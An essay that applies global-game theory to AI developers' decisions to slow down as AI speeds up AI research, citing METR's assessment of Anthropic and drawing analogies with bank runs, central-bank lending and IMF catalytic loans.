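# Conditional pause pledges, compensation and liability as ways to make AI developers slow down sooner

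## The decision to slow down as a threshold problem

Conditional pause pledges, compensation and liability are ways to change what an AI developer stands to lose if it slows down while its competitors carry on. A conditional pledge is a promise to slow down that takes effect only if enough others do too. Compensation pays a developer for slowing down, and liability makes continuing more expensive. A fourth tool, the backstop, is a third party's promise to cover a developer's losses if it slows down and the others don't follow. People discuss all four because AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a developer worried by this may still not want to slow down alone.

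In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By slowing, he meant that companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that companies halt development. "Slowing" has the same sense here. His argument depends on coordination, because a company that slows by itself has no assurance that it will keep its commercial advantage.

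A developer that can't be sure what the others will do has to decide how strong the signs of acceleration must be before it slows. Economists have studied similar problems for decades, mostly about investors and currency traders, using a branch of game theory called global games. In a global game, each player observes the state of the world with a little private noise, and that noise often leaves a single equilibrium where there would otherwise be several.

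### What a developer sees

The best-documented case of a developer speeding itself up is Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, worked with the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

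Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capabilities, includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. As Cotra (2026) paraphrased it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development.

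Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the company has already crossed it. However, METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier era. METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a doubling against METR's baseline is less than a doubling against Anthropic's.

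The estimate also depends on the method. METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores on it had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica. Anthropic's technical card for Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7; METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

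Then there is the shape of the curve. A forum user who redrew METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the points also fit a single large jump, at the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This is one person's refit of a chart and I wouldn't lean on it

 heavily, but the distinction matters for anyone deciding whether to slow. A jump is over once it has happened. A steeper slope keeps adding up, and if AI causes it, the slope may get steeper still.

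Staff impressions are limited evidence of how much AI speeds up development. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly objected to a staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Cotra finds the figure of 12 less absurd than it looks. She reasons that doubling overall progress without extra compute requires finding algorithmic improvements some 2 to 3 times faster. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments count equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. After accounting for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a speed-up of about 10 times.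 She calls this very uncertain, and it depends on a very simple production model, but it means that employees could work 12 times faster while the company's overall progress only doubles.

Outsiders see far less than this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa wrote, the company thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore judged it plausible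 that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

The evidence is also unlikely to become clearer by itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Each developer therefore has its own acceleration signal, a noisy reading from its own data of how far AI is speeding up AI research. It knows that its competitors have readings too, but doesn't know what they are.

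### What slowing is worth

Suppose there are many developers, each too small to matter much by itself. Each chooses once, at the same time as the rest, whether to slow or to continue. Compared with continuing, a developer that slows gains

θ − c(1 − l).

Here l, the share slowing, is the fraction of developers that slow, from 0 to 1. The value of slowing, θ, is what a developer gains by slowing if all the others slow too. It rises with the true degree of acceleration, because the faster AI improves itself, the more there is to gain from letting safety work catch up. The lone-slowing cost, c, is the competitive loss (customers, staff, investors) that a developer takes when it slows and nobody else does. This loss falls linearly to zero as l rises to 1, so a developer gets θ − c if it slows alone and θ if all the others slow too.

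With c = 10, the gain from slowing looks like this:

| Value of slowing (θ) | Nobody else slows | Half slow | All slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 |
| 3 | −7 | −2 | 3 |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | −3 | 2 | 7 |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Regardless of what the others do, a developer does better to continue in the top row, where θ = −1, and to slow down in the bottom row, where θ = 11. In the three rows between, the better choice depends on what the others do.

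When θ = 7 and everybody knows it, a developer that slows gains 7 if all the others slow and loses 3 if they all continue. So if each developer expects the rest to slow, all of them slow, and if each expects the rest to continue, none of them slow. Either expectation comes true. The same holds for every θ between 0 and c. Game theorists call this multiple equilibria, meaning several outcomes that are each stable once expected. There is also a balancing point between the two outcomes, where a share of exactly 1 − θ/c slows (30% at θ = 7) and developers are indifferent. This point is unstable because one more developer slowing would make slowing worthwhile for everybody, and one fewer would make it worthwhile for nobody.

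If the theory stops here, a policymaker can't use it to predict whether developers will slow down at θ = 7, or whether paying 1 to each developer that slows would make any difference. Slowing and not slowing are both possible outcomes, with or without the payment.

### A little private noise

Now suppose that no developer observes θ directly. Each gets a reading x = θ + e, where the error e averages zero and is drawn separately for each developer from the same distribution. Developers otherwise know only that θ could lie anywhere in a wide range that includes values below 0 and above c.

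Suppose developers slow down when their reading is above some level k. Then k can be an equilibrium threshold only if a developer whose reading is exactly k is indifferent between slowing down and not. What share of the other developers does that developer expect to slow down?

The other developers who slow are those with readings above k, which is this developer's own reading, so the share that slows depends on where its reading ranks. If its reading is 5, θ might be 4 and its error +1, in which case most other readings are lower and few developers will slow. Or θ might be 6 and its error −1, in which case most will. Nothing the developer knows favours one rank over another, so it has to treat every share slowing, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.

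Let F(e) be the probability that an error is below e. Another developer slows if its error is greater than k − θ, so the share slowing is 1 − F(k − θ). For the developer at the threshold, k − θ equals its own error e, so the share is 1 − F(e). Because e is itself a random draw from F, F(e) is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the share slowing. This holds however large the errors are and whether or not they follow a bell curve.

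If every share is equally likely, the average share is one half. The developer's best estimate of θ is its own reading, k, so its expected gain from slowing is k − c/2. Setting that to zero gives the threshold:

θ* = c/2.

With c = 10, developers slow when their reading of the value of slowing is above 5. Only a developer at that threshold holds the equal-likelihood belief. A developer whose reading is far above 5 is confident that nearly everyone will slow, and one whose reading is far below 5 is confident that nearly nobody will.

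That shows 5 is an equilibrium. It is also the only one, which can be shown by working inwards from extreme readings. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between −1 and +1. A developer with a reading above 10 slows whatever it expects the others to do. A developer with a reading of 9 knows this, and puts the chance that any given competitor has a reading above 10 at one in eight. Even if all the rest continue, its expected gain from slowing is 9 − 10 × 7/8, or 0.25, so it slows too. The same calculation shows that every developer with a reading above about 8.9 slows. Once they all know that, the argument also applies to readings just below 8.9, and the bound falls to 8.1, then 7.5, then 7.1, and on towards 5. Similarly, developers with readings below 0 continue, and that bound rises through 1.1, 1.9 and 2.5, also towards 5, which rules out any other equilibrium.

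The threshold rules out some slowdowns that would benefit every developer. If the true θ is 3, readings fall between 2 and 4 and nobody slows, although each developer would gain 3 if all of them did. The same happens for any θ between 0 and 5, leaving aside readings close to the threshold, because developers fear slowing alone rather than because they doubt the danger. At θ = 7, where both outcomes were possible under common knowledge, all of them slow.

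Because the decision to slow down depends on one threshold, we can calculate how far a payment, a pledge or a liability rule moves it. Each measure discussed below is meant to lower the threshold from 5 to 3.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced this way of reasoning in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), for games with two players and two actions. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended it to a large number of speculators in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). Their *Global Games: Theory and Applications* (2003) sets out the general theory, including the equal-likelihood belief, which they call Laplacian. Its introductory example, an investment game with a threshold of 1/2, is the calculation above with c = 1.

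### What a public reading does

The equilibrium is unique only if developers rely mainly on their private readings of θ. If they also share a public reading, such as an outside evaluator's published assessment, each developer knows something about θ that it knows the others know, and it can no longer treat the rank of its own reading as completely unknown. If the public reading is precise enough relative to the private ones, there are again several equilibria.

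Morris and Shin gave the exact condition for errors that follow a bell curve. Write α for the precision of the public reading and β for that of the private ones, precision being one over the variance. Adapted to the formula used here, the threshold is unique whatever the public reading turns out to be if

c² × α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π.

With c = 10 and private errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the public reading must have a standard deviation of at least about 1.74. If it is more precise than that, "most slow" and "most continue" both become stable again for some values of the public reading.

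In this model, better public measurement therefore gives developers more information about the danger, but it may also make each developer's choice depend on what it expects the others to do. METR's published finding on Anthropic, which gives a speed-up factor of 1.3 to 3 with most of the best evidence withheld, looks more like an imprecise public signal than a precise one. This is only an analogy, because nobody knows how to convert a speed-up factor into θ.

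### The theory in the laboratory

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory experimentally in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Participants in groups of 15 chose repeatedly between a safe option with a fixed payoff and a risky one. The risky option paid an amount Y, drawn at random between 10 and 90, but only if enough of the group chose it. The number required fell as Y rose. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each participant saw only a private number within 10 of it. Each session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and the experimenters varied the safe payoff to see whether behaviour changed as the theory predicts.

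The great majority of participants behaved as if they had a threshold, choosing the risky option for numbers above it and the safe option for numbers below it. When the payoffs changed, the thresholds shifted in the predicted direction. The thresholds were closer to the global-game solution when participants had private numbers than when they had common information.

Telling everybody Y made only a small difference in the experiment, although in theory it should bring back multiple equilibria and make behaviour hard to predict. Groups that saw Y still settled on thresholds and were about as predictable as the others. Their thresholds were somewhat more favourable to the risky option than the global-game solution.

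The first result matters more for the question of slowing, because the levers all work by changing payoffs and the experiment supports the claim that changed payoffs move thresholds. It gives less support to the exact number. If developers behaved like the groups that saw Y, they might start to slow at somewhat less than 5. The participants were also playing for modest sums over an hour or two, which puts them in a very different position from companies with shareholders.

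### What the model leaves out

The theory comes from work on investment and currency attacks, and applying it to AI developers is an illustration. The numbers 10 and 5 keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for Anthropic or anyone else.

The assumption that each developer is small is the least troubling of the simplifications. With five equal developers, the one at the threshold thinks it equally likely that none, one, two, three or all four of its competitors will slow, so the expected share is still one half and the threshold is still 5. Differences in size matter more. If one developer is much larger than the rest, its choice alone moves the share slowing, and the others care about its reading in particular. Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin studied the equivalent in currency markets in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004) and found that a large trader makes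 the small ones more willing to attack. A large AI developer known to favour slowing might likewise make the others more willing to slow.

Developers can also wait, watch what a competitor does and change course a month later. George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007) that multiple equilibria can return when players get repeated chances to act and learn from what has already happened.

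The assumption most open to attack is that slowing becomes more attractive as more developers slow. The opposite may be true, because a developer that carries on when everybody else has slowed could take the whole market. The temptation to continue would then be greatest when cooperation is most complete. If that temptation outweighs the safety benefit, the gain from slowing is negative even at l = 1, and the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to continue whatever the others do. In that case reassurance about the others doesn't help, and only changing the payoffs through payment, penalties or enforcement does. Amodei's argument that coordinated pacing would let companies keep their commercial advantage assumes that a developer mainly fears being left behind and would keep to a slowdown that its competitors had joined.

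## How a lender of last resort stops a run

Depositors in a shaky bank face much the same choice as the developers above. The bank has lent out most of their money and can't get it back quickly, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does better to withdraw too. Central banks have long dealt with such runs by acting as lender of last resort, lending to a bank when nobody else will.

### Bagehot's rule

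Walter Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, set out the classic rule in *Lombard Street* (1873). He argued that in a panic the Bank of England should lend as much as people ask for, at a very high interest rate, against any security normally considered good. The high rate protects the Bank's reserve and discourages people from borrowing "out of idle precaution". The Bank has to lend freely because refusing one borrower with good security frightens all the rest, and Bagehot thought the news would spread through the money market in half an hour. The Bank could still refuse bad securities without making the panic worse. Economists now usually state the rule as lending to banks that are solvent but illiquid, meaning that they own more than they owe but can't turn their assets into cash in time.

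Bagehot drew on the Bank of England's own history. In the panic of 1825, the Bank first lent as little as possible, and credit nearly stopped. It then lent against almost any collateral, and Bagehot attributed the recovery to that change. When the finance house Overend and Gurney failed in 1866, the Bank had a reserve of £5.8 million. It lent £13 million within days, until the reserve was empty and the government had to help.

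Some economists have since argued that the rule is out of date. They say a bank in trouble can now borrow from other banks and professional investors, who can judge whether it is sound. If it is, they will lend to it, so a solvent bank should never run out of cash. The central bank then only has to keep enough money in the market as a whole, which it can do by buying government bonds. Diamond, in *Banking Policy and Monetary Policy* (2022), favours a lender of last resort that does more. He thinks buying government bonds would not rescue the market for banks' short-term funding, because the two markets are too separate. He also points out that if enough depositors expect a run because they believe nobody will lend to the bank, they can cause one.

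*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) answered the objection with a global game. In its model, a solvent bank can fail even though its depositors are well-informed professionals and it can sell its loans in a market whose prices reflect everything investors know.

### How a solvent bank fails

Take a bank with deposits (D) of 100 and equity (E) of 10, which is the owners' own money. It keeps 20 in cash (M) and lends out 90 (I). Each unit lent will eventually pay back R. These numbers are only an illustration, and deposits earn no interest here. If nobody withdraws early, the bank can pay everyone as long as its loans and cash together cover its deposits, so it is solvent if R is at least

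Rs = (D − M)/I.

Here that is 80/90, or about 0.89. In other words, the loans have to be worth at least 80.

Depositors can also withdraw before borrowers repay their loans. Once withdrawals exceed its cash, the bank has to sell loans quickly, and buyers pay only 1/(1 + λ) of what the loans are worth, where λ is the fire-sale cost. In this example λ is 0.25, so loans sell for 80% of their value. In an earlier version of the paper, Rochet and Vives (2002) gave a reason for the discount. Suppose individual loans are worth anything from 80% to 120% of the average, the bank knows what each one is worth, and each investor is too small to buy more than one. An investor who fears getting the worst loan will offer no more than 80%. A central bank can buy the whole portfolio, so it gets average quality and can pay full value.

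Now suppose R = 1, so that the loans are worth 90. If everyone stays, the bank has assets of 110 against deposits of 100. But if 80% of depositors withdraw, it owes them 80 immediately. It pays 20 from cash and raises the other 60 by selling loans worth 75. That leaves loans worth 15 to cover the remaining deposits of 20, and the bank fails. In general, if a share x withdraws and x is greater than the liquidity ratio m = M/D, the bank fails when

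R < Rs × (1 + λ(x − m)/(1 − m)).

Fund managers decide whether to withdraw on the depositors' behalf. A manager gets a benefit B from withdrawing the money or leaving it in a bank that survives, and nothing from leaving it in a bank that fails. Withdrawing reduces the manager's payoff by C, perhaps because it means admitting to a bad investment. If P is the probability that the bank fails, the expected payoff is B − C from withdrawing and (1 − P)B from staying. A manager therefore withdraws if P is greater than C/B, a ratio that Rochet and Vives call γ. Let γ be 0.2, so that a manager is indifferent when the chance of failure is 20%.

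If everybody knew R, everyone would withdraw when the loans are worth less than 80, and nobody would when they are worth more than 100, because the bank could then survive even a complete run. Between 80 and 100, either outcome would again be an equilibrium. As with developers, only one equilibrium remains if people instead have sufficiently precise private readings of R.

When those readings are extremely precise, or the managers have no shared information at all, a manager at the threshold treats every share of withdrawals as equally likely. The chance that more than 80% withdraw is then 20%, which is exactly γ. So the bank on the borderline is one that can survive withdrawals of up to 80%, or 1 − γ, and no more. Putting x = 1 − γ into the failure condition gives the critical return:

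R* = Rs × (1 + λ(1 − γ − m)/(1 − m)).

If γ and m add up to 1 or more, R* equals Rs. In the example, R* is about 1.06, which corresponds to loans worth 95. With 80% withdrawn, such a bank sells loans worth 75 and has 20 left, just enough for the remaining depositors. A bank whose loans are worth between 80 and 95 is therefore solvent but fails anyway.

The band between Rs and R* depends on how the bank finances itself and how badly its loans sell:

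| Change to the example | Solvent if R is above | Survives if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Loans sell for two-thirds of their value (λ = 0.5) | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Withdrawing costs managers more (γ = 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Equity of 20, with the extra 10 lent out | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cash of 40, loans of 70 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cash of 80, loans of 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Extra equity helps mainly by making the bank more solvent, although it also narrows the band slightly. Enough cash eliminates the band, but this bank would have to hold 80 in cash and could lend only 30 instead of 90. Rochet and Vives conclude that regulators could prevent these failures with cash and equity requirements alone, but typically at too high a cost in lost returns.

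Economists have long disagreed about whether runs are self-fulfilling panics or reactions to bad news. In this model they are both, because bad news about the loans determines whether the panic happens. Rochet and Vives cite Gary Gorton's finding that business-cycle indicators predicted American banking panics in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which fits the model. The finding doesn't prove that solvent banks failed in those panics, because the indicators would also predict the failure of insolvent banks.

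### What the central bank's loan changes

Suppose the central bank can see R and promises to lend any solvent bank whatever it needs at an interest rate r. The bank no longer has to sell loans at a discount, so r replaces λ in the formula. If r is 5%, the borderline bank borrows 60, repays 63 and still owes 20 to the depositors who stayed. It survives if its loans are worth at least 83, so the band shrinks from 80–95 to 80–83, and it disappears if r is zero.

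This is Bagehot's rule without the very high rate. At 25%, borrowing from the central bank would be no better than the fire sale. Rochet and Vives accept that a high rate discourages banks from borrowing when they don't need to, but they leave that problem out of their model. They also cite Antoine Martin's argument that Bagehot wanted high rates because the gold standard limited what the Bank of England could lend. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Reserve supplied so much money that the rate at which banks lend to each other fell as low as zero on several days.

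The promise works this well only if the central bank can tell which banks are solvent. If its reading of R is noisy too, it will sometimes lend to an insolvent bank and lose public money. Publishing a very precise reading is also risky, because shared information can bring back multiple equilibria. Rochet and Vives suggest that this may justify central bankers' habit of speaking vaguely.

Eliminating the whole band may not even be desirable. In an extension of the model, the threat of withdrawals makes the bank's manager work hard, so some closures are needed to keep up the pressure. If managers are hard to motivate, the authorities should close some banks that are still solvent, and the central bank has to commit to not rescuing them. That promise is hard to keep, because once the manager's work is done, closing a bank early is always wasteful. If managers are easier to motivate, even some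 insolvent banks are worth helping, at a loss that taxes or insurance premiums would have to cover.

### A promise nobody draws on

A central bank that makes this promise may never have to lend. Suppose the managers of the bank with loans worth 90 have very precise readings. If they believe the promise, they know the bank will survive, so none of them withdraws and the bank borrows nothing. If they don't believe it, they all withdraw, and the central bank has to lend 80 to keep its promise. It gets the money back when the loans pay out.

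Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort* (1989), traced this idea to Henry Thornton, a British economist who argued in 1802 that the expectation of a strong response could by itself end a panic. In the panic of 1847, the British government gave the Bank of England written permission to break the legal limit on its reserves if necessary, and the panic eased without the Bank using it. The government did the same in 1857, but that letter, according to *Lombard Street*, was "not only issued, but used".

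The best modern example is the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2012. Investors were demanding high interest rates to lend to Italy and Spain, whose two-year bond yields had peaked at around 7% in autumn 2011, according to *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*. (A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at the current price.) High rates make a government's debt more expensive to service and default more likely, so investors' fear of a default can help cause one.

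On 26 July Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On 2 August he announced it might buy government bonds, and on 6 September the bank published the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no advance limit on how much the bank could buy. Purchases would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run, and the ECB would accept the same treatment as other creditors if a country couldn't pay. A country first had to agree to a programme with the euro area's rescue funds and keep to its conditions. The ECB kept full discretion over when to start and stop buying.

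Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how yields moved on the day of each of the three announcements and the day after. They controlled for surprises in 151 kinds of economic data to separate the effect of the announcements from that of other events. Italian and Spanish two-year yields fell by a total of about 2 percentage points across the three announcements, and ten-year yields by about 1 point, while German and French yields barely moved. The falls persisted over a five-day window. By August 2014 no country had asked for help under the programme, so yields had fallen without the ECB buying any bonds through it.

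Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, but the effect is hard to put down to chance because it was large and concentrated in the two troubled countries. It is less certain that the effect shows the end of a run. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* looked at OMT together with an earlier programme under which the ECB did buy bonds, and broke down the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields. Lower default risk accounted for 37% of the fall, and a lower risk that countries would leave the euro and repay in a new currency accounted for 13%. The other half came from a reduction in bond-market distortions that can push yields up even if nobody fears a default.

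### From depositors to developers

The parts of the bank run correspond to the parts of the decision to slow as follows:

| Bank run | Decision to slow |
|---|---|
| Fund manager | AI developer |
| Leaving the money in | Slowing |
| Withdrawing | Continuing to race |
| Return on the bank's loans (R) | Value of slowing (θ) |
| Fire-sale cost (λ) | Lone-slowing cost (c), mostly lost market position |
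| Solvent but illiquid (R between Rs and R*) | Slowing would benefit all, but nobody slows (θ between 0 and c/2) |
| Central-bank loan | Backstop |

A central bank makes the fire sale cheaper, and a backstop would do the same for slowing alone. If it pays a fraction g of a slowing developer's competitive loss, which we can call the loss cover, the gain from slowing becomes θ − (1 − g)c(1 − l). The threshold falls to

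θ* = (1 − g)c/2.

With c = 10, covering 40% of the loss lowers the threshold from 5 to 3. If θ is 4 and developers' readings are precise, they all slow, so nobody suffers a competitive loss and the backstop pays nothing. It pays only when some developers slow and others don't. If half of them slow, each developer that slows loses 5 and receives 2.

However, an AI backstop would also pay nothing if nobody believed in it, because no developer would slow down and have losses to claim. In 2012, falling yields showed that the ECB's promise was working even though the bank bought nothing. If a backstop for developers went unused for years, only their behaviour would show whether it had worked or been ignored.

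The comparison with banking fails on repayment. The central bank lends to a solvent bank because the bank's own loans will be repaid later, so it only has to cover the shortfall until then. A developer that slows alone may lose customers and researchers for good, and it holds no asset that will later repay the backstop. The payment would have to be a funded grant or insurance payout. If AI is speeding up AI research, the competitors' lead could also keep growing after the developer returns to full speed.

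Depositors in a run want cash, which a central bank can create. Humphrey explains that the Bank of England could meet a panic because the public would accept its notes as readily as gold, and only the Bank could issue them. A developer that has fallen behind wants its position back, but a third party can only offer it money. The third party would also have to work out how much of the lost business was due to slowing and how much to a worse product, which is harder than valuing a portfolio of loans.

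Developers, unlike depositors in a bank run, may also be tempted to carry on because everyone else is slowing. A depositor who withdraws gets back only the original deposit, however many others stay. Suppose carrying on is worth an extra 4 to a developer, not counted in θ, when all the others slow, and proportionally less when fewer do. The threshold then rises from 5 to 7, because a developer at the threshold expects half of the others to slow and so expects to gain an extra 2 by continuing. A backstop that covers 40% of the cost of slowing alone lowers the threshold only to 5, where it would have been with no temptation and no backstop.

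More cover doesn't solve this, because it reduces the fear of slowing alone but not the reward for racing. If the backstop pays more than 60% of the loss, a developer can gain more by racing while everyone else slows (4) than it can still lose by slowing alone. Each developer then becomes less willing to slow as more of the others do, so the reasoning that produced a single threshold no longer applies.

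## How partial loans can bring in other lenders

Countries can suffer runs too. In the 1990s, foreign lenders became unwilling to renew large short-term loans to Mexico, Thailand, South Korea, Brazil and several other countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in this position, but its money is limited, so it usually lends less than the country needs and counts on private lenders to supply the rest. Economists call it a catalytic effect when limited support from one party leads others to join voluntarily. A backstop for AI developers would probably need a catalytic effect too, because few sponsors could cover everything a slowing developer might lose.

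### The dispute over rescues

Economists who saw these crises mainly as panics, including Jeffrey Sachs and Stanley Fischer, wanted an international lender of last resort with enough money to stop any run. The Meltzer Commission, which reviewed the IMF for the US Congress, put more blame on bad policy. It argued that large rescues subsidise insolvent countries and create moral hazard, meaning that governments and their lenders take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. It wanted rescues to be small and rare, even if that left some runs unchecked.

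The IMF and the large Western economies settled on a middle course of partial loans tied to policy reforms. These loans were supposed to restore private lenders' confidence if a country was closer to illiquid than insolvent. Critics replied that this could work only if the IMF had enough money to fill a financing gap of any size, because otherwise lenders who expected a run would still have good reason to join it.

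Another option is a standstill, in which the country suspends payments so that nobody can withdraw. According to a Bank of England working paper, *Bail out or work out?* (2004), a standstill and a last-resort loan are equivalent if the country is merely illiquid. If it is insolvent, writing down its debts is better than bailing it out because a write-down creates no moral hazard.

In *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* (2003; final version 2006), Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini used a global game to answer the critics of partial loans.

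### Why a partial loan can be enough

The players in the model are many private fund managers, a government and the IMF. The fund managers decide whether to renew their loans to the country, much like the managers in Rochet and Vives' bank. The government decides whether to carry out costly reforms. The IMF is a single large lender that wants to help illiquid countries but not insolvent ones. It decides at the same time as the managers, using its own noisy reading of the country's finances, so the managers can't be sure it will lend.

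Suppose the country has the same balance sheet as the bank in the earlier example, with private debts of 100 (D), cash of 20 (M) and 90 invested in projects (I), which sell for 80% of their value in a hurry (λ = 0.25). Now the IMF may lend it an amount L at no interest. If a share x of the private money leaves and the cash and the IMF loan don't cover it, the country avoids default only if the return on its projects is at least

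Rs + λ(xD − M − L)/I.

Every unit the IMF lends is one that the country doesn't have to raise in a fire sale. The loan also affects how many managers withdraw in the first place. Corsetti and colleagues needed numerical methods for the general case, but the answer is simple if the IMF's reading is far more precise than the managers'. As with the bank, the country on the borderline can survive withdrawals of exactly 80%, so its projects have to be worth

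95 − L/4.

An IMF loan of 20 lowers the required value from the bank's 95 to 90. A loan of 60 lowers it to 80, the minimum for solvency, so every solvent country survives.

In one example, a country's projects are worth 92. Without the IMF, managers with precise readings all withdraw and the country defaults. If the IMF stands ready to lend 20, the managers all renew their private loans, which total 100, and the country may never have to borrow the 20.

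The critics' argument holds if everybody knows for certain that the projects are worth 92. If all the managers then withdrew, the country would pay out 40 from its cash and the IMF loan and raise the other 60 by selling projects worth 75. It would be left with projects worth 17 and a debt of 20 to the IMF, so it would default, and the managers would have been right to run. It would take a loan of 32 to rule out that run, and 80 to rule out runs on every solvent country. The private noise makes the smaller loan of 20 effective because a manager near the threshold can't be sure that everyone else will withdraw.

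But if the projects are worth 85, a promise of 20 achieves nothing. The managers all withdraw, and the IMF doesn't lend because it sees that the country will default anyway.

The IMF's information matters as much as its money. In the paper's numerical examples, the IMF gains 2 by lending to a country that survives and loses 10 by lending to one that defaults, so it lends only when it is at least five-sixths sure of survival. If its reading is much noisier than the managers', it will be that sure about a borderline country only one time in six. The managers therefore rely less on the promised loan, and a loan of 20 lowers the required value of the projects from 95 to only about 94, instead of to 90. Corsetti and colleagues proved more generally that a larger loan and a better-informed IMF each lower all the thresholds, including the reading at which private managers are willing to stay.

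### When support encourages reform

So far the government has played no part in the model. Now suppose it can raise the average return on the country's projects from RN to RA through politically difficult reforms. It decides whether to make them before anyone knows how the projects will turn out, and the IMF can't see whether it has made the effort. The usual worry is that it will make less effort if it expects a rescue.

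Corsetti and colleagues found that this depends on how likely a crisis is. Write R̄ for the lowest return at which the country survives with IMF support. When private readings are very precise, a larger loan weakens the incentive to reform if

R̄ < (RA + RN)/2,

and strengthens it if R̄ is above that midpoint.

The reason is that a slightly larger loan lowers R̄ slightly, so it rescues only countries whose returns would have fallen just short. What matters is whether a country is more likely to be in that position with reform or without it. The paper has an example in which reform raises the average return from 1.20 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.08. From those figures one can work out what happens when extra support lowers R̄ by 0.01:

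| | R̄ = 1.15 | R̄ = 1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis without reform | 27% | 89% |
| Chance of a crisis with reform | 11% | 73% |
| Fall in that chance from extra support, without reform | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Fall in that chance from extra support, with reform | 2.1 points | 4.3 points |

In the first column, the country will probably be fine anyway, and the extra support is worth more to a government that hasn't reformed. In the second column, the country is in such serious trouble that it will probably have a crisis even if the government reforms, so the political damage from reforming is hard to justify. Extra support makes the reforms more likely to work.

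More support can first encourage reform and then discourage it. In one of the paper's simulations, a government facing poor prospects doesn't reform if the IMF offers very little, because it expects to fail regardless. It reforms at intermediate levels of support, but not once the loan exceeds about a third of the country's debt. If average returns are 0.07 higher and reform costs slightly more, the government reforms even with very little support, but only while support is small.

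These simulations show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Corsetti and colleagues themselves expected moral hazard to be the main concern in designing international rescue funds. They also assume that the IMF can't see the government's effort. This makes the problem harder than it has to be, because in practice the IMF attaches conditions to its loans and checks whether governments meet them.

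### Where a loan changes the outcome

In *Catalytic finance*, Morris and Shin (2006) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model of a debt crisis. A partial loan works if the government's reforms, the private lenders' decisions to stay and the official support each make the others more worthwhile. The loan backfires if the government reforms less because it knows the IMF won't be able to resist rescuing it.

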